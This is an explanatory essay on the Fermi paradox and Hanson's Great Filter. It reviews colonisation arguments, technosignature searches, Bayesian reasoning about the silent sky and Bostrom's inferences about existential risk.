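# The Fermi Paradox and the Great Filter as Arguments about Existential Risk

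## The silent sky and the idea of existential risk

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the many places where civilisations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them. *Where Are They?* (2008), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives round figures of 100 billion stars in our galaxy and 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe. Many of those stars have planets, and many of the planets are older than the Earth. Yet nobody has found a visitor, a signal or large-scale engineering from beyond Earth.

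Most writers on the silent sky have asked whether we are alone, but a smaller group has asked what the silence implies about the human future. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used the title phrase for everything that makes it unlikely that dead matter will give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If part of this filter is still ahead of us, the silence is bad news about our own chances.

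### From a lunch question to an argument

The physicist Enrico Fermi contributed little to the paradox beyond his name. In the summer of 1950, at Los Alamos, he walked to lunch with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, and some of them talked about flying saucers on the way. At the table, after the conversation had moved on, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed, and all understood that he meant extraterrestrials. In *Where Is Everybody?*, Eric Jones reconstructed the story in the 1980s from letters by Fermi's three surviving companions. He dated the lunch using a *New Yorker* cartoon of 20 May 1950, in which little green men carry off the city's trash cans.

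The three memories don't quite agree. Teller thought little came of the question beyond a remark about how far away the neighbours might be. York remembered Fermi going through the probabilities of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluding that we should have had visitors many times over. York also thought Fermi had suggested why we hadn't: interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. That last suggestion already connects the silence with extinction, but York told Jones that this part of the memory was hazy and probably best discounted.

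Robert Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. York's account of the calculation only partly fits this reading, because if Fermi worked out that visitors were overdue, he had noticed at least a puzzle. The published record supports Gray more strongly. Fermi apparently published nothing on the subject, and the phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, two years after the argument it usually refers to.

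That argument comes from Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart began with what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He then sorted the possible explanations into four groups and rejected each.

The first group of explanations is that space travel is infeasible. Hart calculated that a ship bound for another star at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in nuclear fuel, which he thought modest. The second is that extraterrestrials could come but don't, because they prefer contemplation, treat the Earth as a nature reserve, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars. Hart replied that any such explanation has to hold for every species in the galaxy at every point in its history, because a single exception would bring somebody here. The third is that they have not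 had time. Hart supposed that a species settles the hundred nearest stars, that each colony does the same in turn, and that the frontier moves outward at a tenth of the speed of light. Most of the galaxy is then behind the frontier within 650,000 years, or about twice that if the colonists pause between voyages. For lack of time to be the explanation, the first two spacefaring species would have to arise within two million years of each other in a galaxy about ten billion years old. The last group is that visitors came and left, which has the same problem as the second, because every one of them must have chosen not to stay or been unable to. Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in our galaxy.

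In his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines. He imagined a probe with roughly human-level intelligence that would land in another planetary system, mine asteroids, build copies of itself and send them on. This is called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician who showed that self-copying machines are possible in principle. The sender would pay only for the first few probes, so Tipler put the price of exploring the whole galaxy at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. Even with chemical rockets, which would take ten thousand years or more to reach the nearest stars, the probes would explore the galaxy in under 300 million years. This made the puzzle harder, because exploration no longer depended on anyone wanting to make the trip in person.

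The Fermi paradox is also known as the Great Silence, after the title of a paper by Brin (1983). *The Great Silence* reviewed the debate and found that the absence of evidence "places severe burdens on present models". In 1981, US Senator William Proxmire had cited Tipler's argument when he stripped NASA of its funding for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

Gray also argues that this is a *reductio ad absurdum* rather than a paradox, and that it rests on several unproven assumptions: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that they would colonise the Earth, and that they would stay for millions of years. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, argues that the problem remains whatever one calls it. Both points seem right. The assumptions are open to doubt, but if there have been many civilisations, they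 only have to hold for one of them.

There also seems to have been enough time. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) says that the usual estimates for colonising the galaxy range from one million to a hundred million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and one calculation he cites makes the typical Earth-like planet in the galaxy nearly two billion years older.

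### No signals, and no colonies

We have received no signals from other civilisations. A much stronger observation is that nobody has colonised our surroundings and we see no engineering anywhere we look.

The weak observation rests on more than 200 searches since 1960, most of them for radio signals. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes a recent one. Margot's group pointed a 100-metre telescope at fields containing more than 70,000 stars and picked up about 100 million candidate signals, all of which turned out to be human-made. He concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that the search could detect.

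The limit applies only to transmitters that point at us all the time. At the far edge of that range, they must also be some 2,300 times as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo, once the strongest transmitter on Earth. A copy of Arecibo would go undetected beyond about 415 light years. Astronomers describe the whole range of directions, frequencies, signal strengths and times that a search might have to cover as a cosmic haystack. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) estimates that its full survey will cover between 5 and 31 parts in a thousand billion billion (10<sup>21</sup>) of this haystack.

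The strong observation doesn't depend on anyone choosing to send a message. Hanson starts with our solar system, where nobody has taken over the Earth, rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart. Further out, astronomers have had great success in explaining stars and galaxies by ordinary lifeless physics. A civilisation that used a large share of its star's light would probably stand out. A Dyson sphere, which is a swarm of solar collectors around a star, would absorb starlight and would have to give off the energy again as heat, which an infrared telescope could detect.

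Several groups have looked for this waste heat. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and found that none needed a source of heat beyond stars, dust and the glow around central black holes. They infer that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms that catch a quarter of the starlight. An earlier search by Brian Lacki, which they summarise, covered about three million galaxies and found none that was wholly enclosed. Within our own galaxy, a survey of about five million stars found a handful of candidates. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) describes James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of them, and several astronomers suspect that the excess heat comes from dusty galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars.

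This evidence has gaps too. A small probe could sit in the asteroid belt without our knowing, and a civilisation that used one per cent of its galaxy's light would slip past most of the surveys. Still, the strong observation is the harder one to explain away, as *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) also concludes about Fact A, and it is the one that Hanson's argument needs. (Readers who go on to Ćirković's book *The Great Silence* will find the labels used differently. According to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), his "weak" paradox concerns the absence of extraterrestrials from the Solar System, and his "strong" one the absence of traces anywhere.)

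Neither observation covers anything outside our past light cone, the set of places and times from which light could have reached us by now. If a civilisation 100 million light years away began to rebuild its galaxy 50 million years ago, we would still see that galaxy untouched.

### Existential risk

Hart rejected self-destruction, among other explanations, because he thought it implausible that each of 10,000 civilisations had blown itself up. Whether we can infer anything about our own prospects from the silence depends partly on what counts as ruin for a civilisation. Researchers use the term "existential risk" for the risk of such ruin, which Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. Having a car stolen is a personal and endurable risk, for example, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential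 risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of the definition covers catastrophes that humanity survives. One example in Bostrom's 2008 essay is a worldwide totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and mind control to make revolution impossible forever. Nobody would have to die, and the population might even grow, but it would still be an existential catastrophe because it would permanently rule out everything else humanity might have become. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

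An existential catastrophe is therefore different from a failure to spread through space. A permanent tyranny might stay on its home planet, which would help to explain an empty sky, or it might settle the galaxy, where its neighbours could see it. A happy civilisation might also never leave home. The silence is direct evidence only about whether civilisations spread, and drawing conclusions about existential risk from it takes a further step.

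### Updating on evidence

How far should an observation like the silence change anyone's mind? The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in the form of odds. Take two rival hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

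The SETI blog Dream of the Open Channel (2013) gives a relevant example. Suppose that either one of a thousand closed boxes contains a diamond or none does, and that you start at even odds, 1 to 1. You open two boxes and find them empty. The chance of this was 998 in 1,000 if there is a diamond, and it was certain if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.998, which lowers your probability that there is a diamond from 50% to 49.95%. If you open 500 boxes and find nothing, the ratio is 0.5, the odds become 1 to 2, and the probability falls to a third. Someone who started at 3 to 1 would apply the same ratio but end at 3 to 2, or 60%, so the two of you would still disagree.

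Radio astronomers have searched for only a small fraction of possible signals, so their failure to detect any is weak evidence against a few faint or intermittent transmitters. It is much stronger evidence against powerful beacons being common. If one star in a thousand had such a beacon trained on us, Margot's group should have detected dozens of them. The same null result can therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 or close to 0, depending on which hypotheses one compares.

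### Evidence that observers cannot help finding

Unlike the silent sky, our own existence might seem to be evidence that intelligence arises fairly often, since it arose on the one planet we have studied closely.

This inference suffers from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can observe a situation with no observers in it. Suppose a railway asks its passengers whether its night trains run empty. No passenger will ever report an empty train, even if nine trains in ten have nobody aboard. Every passenger can truthfully say "There was someone on my train" whether empty trains are common or rare, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the railway learns nothing about how often its trains run empty unless it asks someone who also sees the empty ones, such as the drivers.

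Bostrom compares two hypotheses: that intelligent life arises on a good share of suitable planets, and that it arises on perhaps one in a million billion. Under either hypothesis, every observer comes from a planet where intelligence arose, so finding ourselves on such a planet gives us no reason to prefer the first. The argument requires a universe large enough for the rare event to happen somewhere. The observable universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, and if each had one suitable planet, odds of one in a million billion would still produce about ten million civilisations.

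Not everyone accepts that the ratio is exactly 1. Some philosophers hold that our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like us. The two best-known rules for such cases, the Self-Indication Assumption and the Self-Sampling Assumption, give different answers.

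## Hanson's derivation of the Great Filter

Hanson wrote his essay in 1996 and revised it in 1998. He begins by estimating that our descendants have a better than one in a thousand chance of starting what he calls an explosion within the next million years. In an explosion, a civilisation spreads at close to the speed of light and uses most of the matter and energy it can reach. Once it is too large for any single disaster to destroy, only another explosion should be able to stop it. If our descendants have this chance, earlier civilisations presumably had it too.

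### Nine stages and one data point

Hanson divides the path from dead matter to an explosion into nine stages:

1. the right star system, with organic molecules
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. where we are now
9. a colonisation explosion

Hanson doesn't claim that the list is complete. Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past stage came about, and these accounts make no step look especially improbable. Technological optimists have a similar account of how we get from the eighth stage to the ninth: economies keep growing, competitors move into new territory when they can, and nothing in physics seems to forbid starships. Together, these accounts predict a universe full of colonies.

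Hanson's one data point is that no colonizing explosion has reached us and nothing we can see looks rebuilt. At least one of the stories must therefore be wrong, but we can't tell from this which one. If biologists have underestimated how hard it is for the first cell to form, we can be fairly relaxed about the future. If the story about the last step is wrong, something stops nearly every civilization that gets as far as we have.

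Physicists could also be wrong. Interstellar space may be too harsh for anyone to cross at a useful speed, in which case we have a good chance of surviving but little chance of reaching other stars. Hanson even considers whether advanced civilisations create new universes in the laboratory, and whether the process reliably destroys anyone nearby who might have colonised this one.

Hanson complains that each discipline prefers to put the filter in another discipline's field. For example, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that either a civilisation destroys itself or all its members lose their territorial instincts. Hanson found no support for this in social science. He guessed that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, which he thinks we understand least.

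### Counting in orders of magnitude

Let $N$ be the number of stars and let $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k$ be the chances of passing each step, given that a site has passed all the earlier ones. The expected number of explosions is the product of all these numbers, and the data point requires that

$$N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k \lesssim 1$$

The product can be a little above one, because we might have found no explosions by chance. If explosions start independently and the expected number is one, the chance of finding none is 37%. It falls to 5% if the expected number is three, and to less than one in 20,000 if it is ten.

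The filter is easier to calculate in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If one site in a thousand passes a step, that step contributes three orders to the filter. The observable universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so the steps must contribute at least 22 orders in total. Hanson reaches this total with eleven steps that average two orders each, or a factor of 100. One step is getting the right sort of planet around the right sort of star, and another is humanity's success or failure in the near future. The remaining nine are biological, and he estimates their number from the timing of major changes in the fossil record.

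The steps may differ widely from the average. One might contribute 15 orders of magnitude and the rest very little. Even a very improbable step may not account for the whole filter. If life arose only once per galaxy, that would account for about 11 orders of magnitude, and we would still have to explain why nobody has arrived from other galaxies.

The steps behind us make up the past filter and those ahead make up the future filter, so

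$$F_{\text{past}} + F_{\text{future}} \gtrsim 22$$

where each $F$ is a number of orders of magnitude. Suppose you think the past filter is 20 orders. The future filter must then be at least 2, which gives a civilisation like ours at most a one in a hundred chance of an explosion. Now suppose you learn that a past step to which you had assigned five orders is in fact easy. The past filter falls to 15, the future filter rises to at least 7, and the chance drops to one in ten million. Every order that you take away from the past has to go into the future. Equally, anyone who shares Hanson's hope of better than one in a thousand can put at most 3 orders in the future, and needs at least 19 in the past.

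This trade-off is one for one only if the total filter starts at its minimum, because the data point sets a lower limit on the filter but no upper limit. If the past filter were 30 orders of magnitude, we could discover that a five-order step was easy, and the future filter could still be zero because 25 orders would remain. Even with a past filter that strong, a universe much larger than the part we can see would contain enough planets for us to have arisen. The trade-off therefore constrains only people who think the past steps were just barely hard enough.

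### The light-cone integral

Only colonization explosions inside our past light cone can count as missing, but multiplying the number of stars by the probabilities ignores time. Hanson addresses this in a technical appendix.

Hanson starts with the chance that a given patch of space has launched an explosion by a given age of the universe. For nearby patches, almost the whole history of the universe counts, but an explosion a billion light years away counts only if it began more than about a billion years ago, since a later one could not have reached us. He then works outward in thin shells, weighting each by its volume, which grows with the square of the distance, and by a chance that reflects how much time its civilisations have had. Adding up the shells gives the number of explosions expected to have reached us by now (strictly, by a million years ago). The data point implies that this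 number is not much more than one. If explosions have been equally likely to start at all times, the chance per star is about one in 10<sup>22</sup>, the same as in the simple version.

The calculation assumes that colonists would arrive almost as soon as they became visible, because colonists travelling at nearly the speed of light would follow closely behind the first light from their colonies. We could see slower colonists long before they arrived. Hanson returned to this point in a model he published in 2021.

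### Would anyone expand?

Hanson thinks very little of the filter can be explained by civilisations not wanting to leave home. Life on Earth has filled every niche it could, because only a few members of one species need to try, and those who succeed leave many descendants. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans filled the gap. Hanson expects the same in space even if most of our descendants are content with virtual reality, because they will want matter and energy to run better computers.

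A common reply is that an intelligent species can free itself from its biological drives. Hanson answers that whatever creatures want, those whose wants lead to the most reproduction end up dominating. Crabgrass, he points out, doesn't spread in order to obey a drive. To escape this selection, a civilisation would need central control over reproduction, economic growth and even the spread of ideas. That would be hard, but a sufficiently powerful world government might manage it.

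Bostrom offers five reasons to expect expansion:

- life on Earth has spread wherever it can
- humans have done so too, and now live in orbit at vast expense
- most resources are in space
- a civilisation that prefers to stay at home may change its mind, and a delay of fifty thousand years is too short to matter
- a single expansionist civilisation is enough to fill the galaxy

The first two generalise from one planet, so they are weak evidence about minds that evolved elsewhere. The last, which was also Hart's reply to such explanations, is much stronger, but its strength depends on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose each has a 99% chance of staying at home forever. If a hundred civilisations have reached our stage, there is a 37% chance that all of them stayed. If a billion have, the chance is effectively zero. A preference for staying at home can easily account for two orders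 of magnitude of the filter, but it would have to be extremely uniform to account for ten.

Colonising the galaxy would take a short time, as Hart and Tipler had already calculated. Bostrom estimates that self-replicating probes could do it in a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in twenty million years at a hundredth. Curtis and colleagues infer from similar figures that almost every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled.

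*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) challenges the assumption that civilisations can keep growing exponentially. Such growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation, including ours, and those that last may be the ones that learned to grow slowly. But slow growth isn't enough to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations; growth would have to stop altogether in every one of them. A frontier that advanced at an average of six kilometres a second, slower than a satellite in low Earth orbit, would still cross the galaxy in five billion years.

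A limit on technology avoids the problem of the single exception, because the laws of physics are the same for every species. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that the most mundane explanation that is physically feasible is probably the right one. Technology may level off, which would reduce both what we could detect and the motive to explore. Such a limit would still be part of the Great Filter, which by definition includes whatever keeps civilisations from spreading. It would place part of the filter in our future, in a form that needn't kill anyone.

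Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, tried to find out how low the limit would have to be by designing a project to colonise every galaxy within reach. They assumed that machines can do what nature already does, such as self-replicate, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Their machines mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which power more mining until the whole planet is used up after 31 years. The collectors then power launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies, each carrying a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. If the probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and brake with fusion rockets, six hours of the collectors' output is enough to send two to each of about 760 million galaxies. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, the same launch would take 11,400 years, which is still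 very short on a cosmic scale.

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated how many galaxies civilisations could have reached us from. At half the speed of light, the number is about 2.6 million if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of the speed of light and with a start five billion years ago, it is 388 million. They consider the braking rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest points. Ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. I think a 30-gram machine able to rebuild an industrial civilisation is a very optimistic guess, but the 500-tonne figure means that the argument doesn't depend much on that guess.

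They also give a reason to expand that applies even to a civilisation that doesn't value expansion. A government that would rather leave the universe alone may worry that its dissidents will escape, or that another civilisation will take the resources first. In either case, the safest course is to colonise the universe before they do.

### Civilisations that hide

Hanson's argument requires civilisations to be visible as well as to spread, and Armstrong and Sandberg's work gives less support to the visibility requirement. Hanson expects competition between colonies to favour those that grab and use everything quickly, but this selection takes many generations of colonies, each founding the next. If probes fly directly to their targets, only two or three rounds of copying separate the home world from its furthest colony, so selection has little chance to act and the founders can keep control.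 Armstrong and Sandberg think such a civilisation could take over a galaxy discreetly, and that this would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

This allows a better version of the zoo hypothesis, the idea that other civilisations know about us and deliberately leave us alone. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, explains why the hypothesis is attractive. On the most optimistic assumptions, one technological civilisation arises in our galaxy every year, which makes about ten billion so far. Earth has had a detectable biosphere for billions of years, yet nobody has obviously interfered with it. Crawford concludes that either other civilisations are hiding or there have been very few of them. He leans towards the second explanation because he sees no reason why many civilisations would all follow the same rules.

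Two earlier studies examined that objection. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) points out that a single civilisation can break the treaty, so the zoo needs either a shared motive or a dominant culture that passes its policy on without interruption. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) found, in a toy model, that civilisations formed a single group only if all of them could last much longer than a million years and they arose fairly close together in time. Otherwise the galaxy split into cliques, and one very old civilisation was not enough to unite them.

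Armstrong and Sandberg's version avoids most of this. An early civilisation fills the region with small, durable probes programmed to stop others from building on a large scale. Civilisations don't have to agree on anything, because the early one's decision constrains all latecomers. If a civilisation could reach us from any of 388 million galaxies, one that started near here could have reached about as many, so the zoo could be very large.

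Hanson considers the possibility that advanced civilizations deliberately leave our region undeveloped, like a nature reserve. Because our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, he argues that nearly everything we see would have to be a reserve, which he calls a "common zoo". The keepers would also have to stop every rebel from signalling, and he cites an estimate that the energy of one star could power an intermittent signal detectable across the entire universe. He describes the common zoo as about the most plausible purely social explanation he can construct, but he doesn't find it especially plausible.

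Civilisations might also hide out of fear. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) discusses the "Dark Forest" scenario, in which civilisations keep quiet because any neighbour might attack. Each has its own reason for silence, so no treaty is necessary. But fear is also a reason to seize resources before a rival does, as Armstrong and Sandberg argue, so it isn't clear that frightened civilisations would stay small. In the related Berserker scenario, one civilisation's probes destroy all potential rivals. Hanson asks why such probes wouldn't also colonise the systems they visit, and Armstrong and Sandberg add that the probes would be unlikely to have missed us, since placing them everywhere would take so few resources.

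If the keepers hide perfectly, a zoo looks exactly like an empty universe, and no search can make either more likely. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) therefore separates the versions we can test from those we can't. Crawford suggests a test that would work even against careful keepers. Any spacefaring industry produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space, where they would be hard to collect. Some should have landed on the Moon. Sifting enough lunar soil without finding grains of strange alloys would be evidence against a crowded galaxy, even if its civilizations are hiding.

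### What the searches have excluded

Searches for large-scale engineering test the claim that nothing around us looks rebuilt. Most look for the heat that a Dyson sphere must give off.

Two of the Dyson sphere candidates from the survey of five million stars in our galaxy have just been ruled out. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) recounts that there were seven, all red dwarfs within 1,000 light years. *Project Hephaistos* confirms the suspicion about background galaxies for the two that the James Webb Space Telescope observed, as a dusty galaxy lies about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere would have been more than ten times too small to distinguish from its star, so the extra light comes from the galaxies. The older infrared survey had blurred each star and its neighboring galaxy together.

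The other five candidates are still unresolved, but probably won't be for long. A companion study from *Project Hephaistos* found that the stars themselves are ordinary. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) reports that three of the seven coincide with radio sources. Red dwarfs rarely produce detectable steady radio emission, while active galaxies often do.

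The limits for other galaxies have become much tighter. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) describes a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 that might be turning more than half. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) examined 19,617 nearby galaxies and concluded that at most 0.016% could be producing room-temperature waste heat equal to at least 21% of the Milky Way's starlight.

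Curtis and colleagues object that this method can't identify a candidate, that it assumes a standard brightness for every galaxy, and that it discards galaxies with unusually strong infrared light, which is how a colonised galaxy might look. Because of the assumed brightness, the result limits the total heat rather than the share of each galaxy's starlight that a civilisation uses. Discarding the infrared-bright galaxies seems less serious, because Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with those galaxies included and got almost the same limits. Curtis and colleagues' own method can detect a civilisation that uses 4 to 5% of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, or about 20% in a dusty spiral like ours.

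In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), Lacki reports his search for wholly enclosed galaxies and concludes that the observable universe contains effectively no Type III societies, societies that use the energy of a whole galaxy. His conclusion also relies on other surveys, because his own could detect only enclosures kept almost as cold as empty space.

All of these searches look for construction on an enormous scale. An astronomer in a neighbouring galaxy using Curtis and colleagues' method would notice us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 15 to 30 light years. Crawford cites later work by Lacki suggesting that a neglected swarm of collectors soon grinds itself to dust, so the surveys provide little evidence about builders who died out long ago.

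The size of the filter therefore depends on how far away we think we would notice an explosion. The table repeats the calculation for five such distances, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

| Where an explosion would have come to our notice | Stars | Smallest possible filter |
|---|---|---|
| Our galaxy only | 10<sup>11</sup> | 11 orders |
| Galaxies in the heat survey by Huang and colleagues | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 15 orders |
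| Galaxies that could have reached us at half light speed in two billion years (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 17 orders |
| Galaxies that could have reached us at 99% of light speed in five billion years (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 20 orders |
| The observable universe (Hanson) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 22 orders |

Hanson's 22 orders of magnitude assume that we would notice an explosion almost anywhere in our past light cone. The heat surveys support about 15, and only for civilisations that use a large share of their galaxy's light. Someone who doubts that anyone can travel between galaxies and doesn't trust the heat surveys still has 11 orders to explain. Six steps, at Hanson's average of a factor of 100 each, would be enough to explain them.

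## How Bostrom used the argument

Hanson's arithmetic doesn't show how much of the filter still lies ahead, whether its total is 11 orders of magnitude or 22. Bostrom took up that question because of what it implies about human extinction. In 2002 he thought the lack of any sign of aliens could tell us very little about our prospects. By 2008 he was drawing much bolder conclusions, and wrote that he hoped nobody would ever find a fossil on Mars.

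### A minor piece of evidence

*Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined the term, mostly catalogues these risks in four groups. In a bang, a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life on Earth. In a crunch, people survive but never become what he calls posthuman, with abilities and lifespans far beyond ours. In a shriek, they become posthuman, but in a form that realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses whatever we would value in it.

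The direct way to estimate the total risk is to give every entry in the catalogue a probability and add them up. This takes a lot of guessing about future inventions and the order in which they will arrive. Each group also includes an entry for something unforeseen, and studying known dangers doesn't help much in estimating its probability.

Bostrom therefore adds some indirect methods, which start from general features of the world and skip the details. The Fermi paradox is one. Another is the Doomsday argument, according to which we would be unlikely to find ourselves this early in history if vast numbers of people were still to come. (He thinks that one fails when applied to us.)

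An indirect method can account for dangers that nobody has identified. A life insurer can know how many seventy-year-olds die without knowing why. Similarly, if we knew that a thousand civilisations had reached our stage and none had got further, we would have good reason to worry even if every danger we could name looked manageable.

We have only half of this mortality table, because we know that nobody has visibly spread through space but not how many civilisations got as far as we have. *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity* (2017) shortens Hanson's product of many steps to $N \times p \times q$. Here $N$ is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, $p$ is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our level, and $q$ is the chance that this civilisation goes on to become visible across the universe. The silence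 implies that $p \times q$ is tiny, but that could be because $p$ is tiny, because $q$ is, or because both are fairly small.

This is why Bostrom drew a modest conclusion in 2002. He could name several steps in our past, from the first self-replicating molecules to sexual reproduction, that might have been improbable enough to fully explain why we see no alien civilizations. Given what biologists knew, he wrote, filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about our chances of becoming posthuman, although they might offer subtle hints. He added that finding independent life on another planet would dramatically change this assessment.

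The silence still does something to the odds. Suppose that before looking at the sky you gave 50% to there being no filter, 45% to a filter mostly in the past and 5% to a filter mostly in the future. The empty sky rules out the first. If the other two predict an empty sky equally well, they keep their ratio of nine to one and rise to 90% and 10%. You now think a future filter twice as likely as before, but the ratio came from your views about biology and technology, and the silence did nothing to it. *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, a blog post on late filters, makes the same point with the same three theories. (Some rules for reasoning from our own existence would change the ratio.)

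Near the end of the 2002 paper, Bostrom says it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this his subjective opinion and gives it after weighing the direct and indirect considerations together. He shows no calculation and doesn't derive the number from the silence. He also says the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were about 1%.

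Bostrom's 25% couldn't be an estimate of the future filter, because it includes some disasters that would be easy to see from far away. One of the disasters he calls "whimpers" is a race to colonise space, won by whoever spends everything on launching more colonists. Such a race might leave nothing we value, but it would fill space with visible activity.

### What could stop nearly everyone?

Bostrom dropped most of his earlier caution in an essay commissioned by BBC Radio 3, *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope* (2007). He told listeners that if the filter is not behind us, humanity is "doomed to fail" to reach technological maturity. He had no new biological evidence for this, and listed much the same improbable steps in our past as in the earlier paper. But his gloomy statements are all conditional on the filter being ahead of us, which he didn't assert. He thought it most likely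 that our galaxy contains no other advanced civilisations because intelligent life hardly ever arises.

Bostrom argues in the essay that a future filter must do permanent damage. Rome and the Maya cities fell, but a collapse that delays a civilisation by a thousand years is "a sneeze" when some planets are billions of years older than ours. A species could fail a thousand times before it succeeded and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. Bostrom thought we might eventually recover even from a nuclear war, an environmental disaster or a deadly superbug.

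*Where Are They?*, the 2008 essay, adds a second requirement. A risk may have a good chance of destroying humanity and still be a poor candidate for the filter, because the filter has to destroy virtually all advanced civilisations. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fail this test. They might kill off a significant number of civilisations, but some would be lucky, and the lucky ones could go on to fill the universe. Bostrom thinks the best candidates are dangers that arise from technological discovery. There might be some technology such that

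- (a) virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover it, and
- (b) its discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster.

This test is more demanding when more civilisations reach our stage. In the notation above, the number that do is $N \times p$, so $q$ can't be much more than $1/(N \times p)$. If a million civilisations have got this far, the future filter must stop all but about one of them. A danger that ruined 90% would leave 100,000 civilisations free to expand, and even one that ruined 99.9% would leave a thousand. But if only ten ever got this far, a danger that ruined 90% would be enough.

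Dangers can also combine. Six independent dangers that each stop 90% of civilisations would together let through one in a million, although each would fail the test on its own. Bostrom's test is therefore good for judging whether a single danger could account for the whole filter, but a danger that fails it may still contribute. Asteroids probably contribute very little. In 2002 Bostrom estimated that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and that causing human extinction would probably take a larger one. A civilisation at our stage is also already learning to prevent such impacts. Bostrom thought that with enough warning we would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid with a nuclear bomb.

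Technology is a better candidate because it can make civilisations fail for the same reason. Asteroid strikes on different planets are independent, so some planets escape. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and if they allow some easy and irresistible way to destroy a planet, every species that keeps doing physics will discover it. This makes (a) fairly easy to believe. Condition (b) is much harder to satisfy, since the discovery has to ruin every species, however cautious it is and however many governments it has. Nuclear weapons don't seem to be dangerous enough. We have survived eight decades with them, and Bostrom's list of existential risks includes nuclear war only with stockpiles much larger than today's.

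The same list includes a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) with destructive goals. Bostrom doesn't apply his own test to this entry, and the result depends on whether the machine would then spread through space itself.

### From a filter ahead to our own failure

If the filter is ahead of us, almost all species like ours go extinct before they can colonise space. Bostrom reasons that we should then expect the same, since we have no reason to think we will be luckier than most. We would have to give up hope of colonising the galaxy, and fear that human history will end soon, or at least too early.

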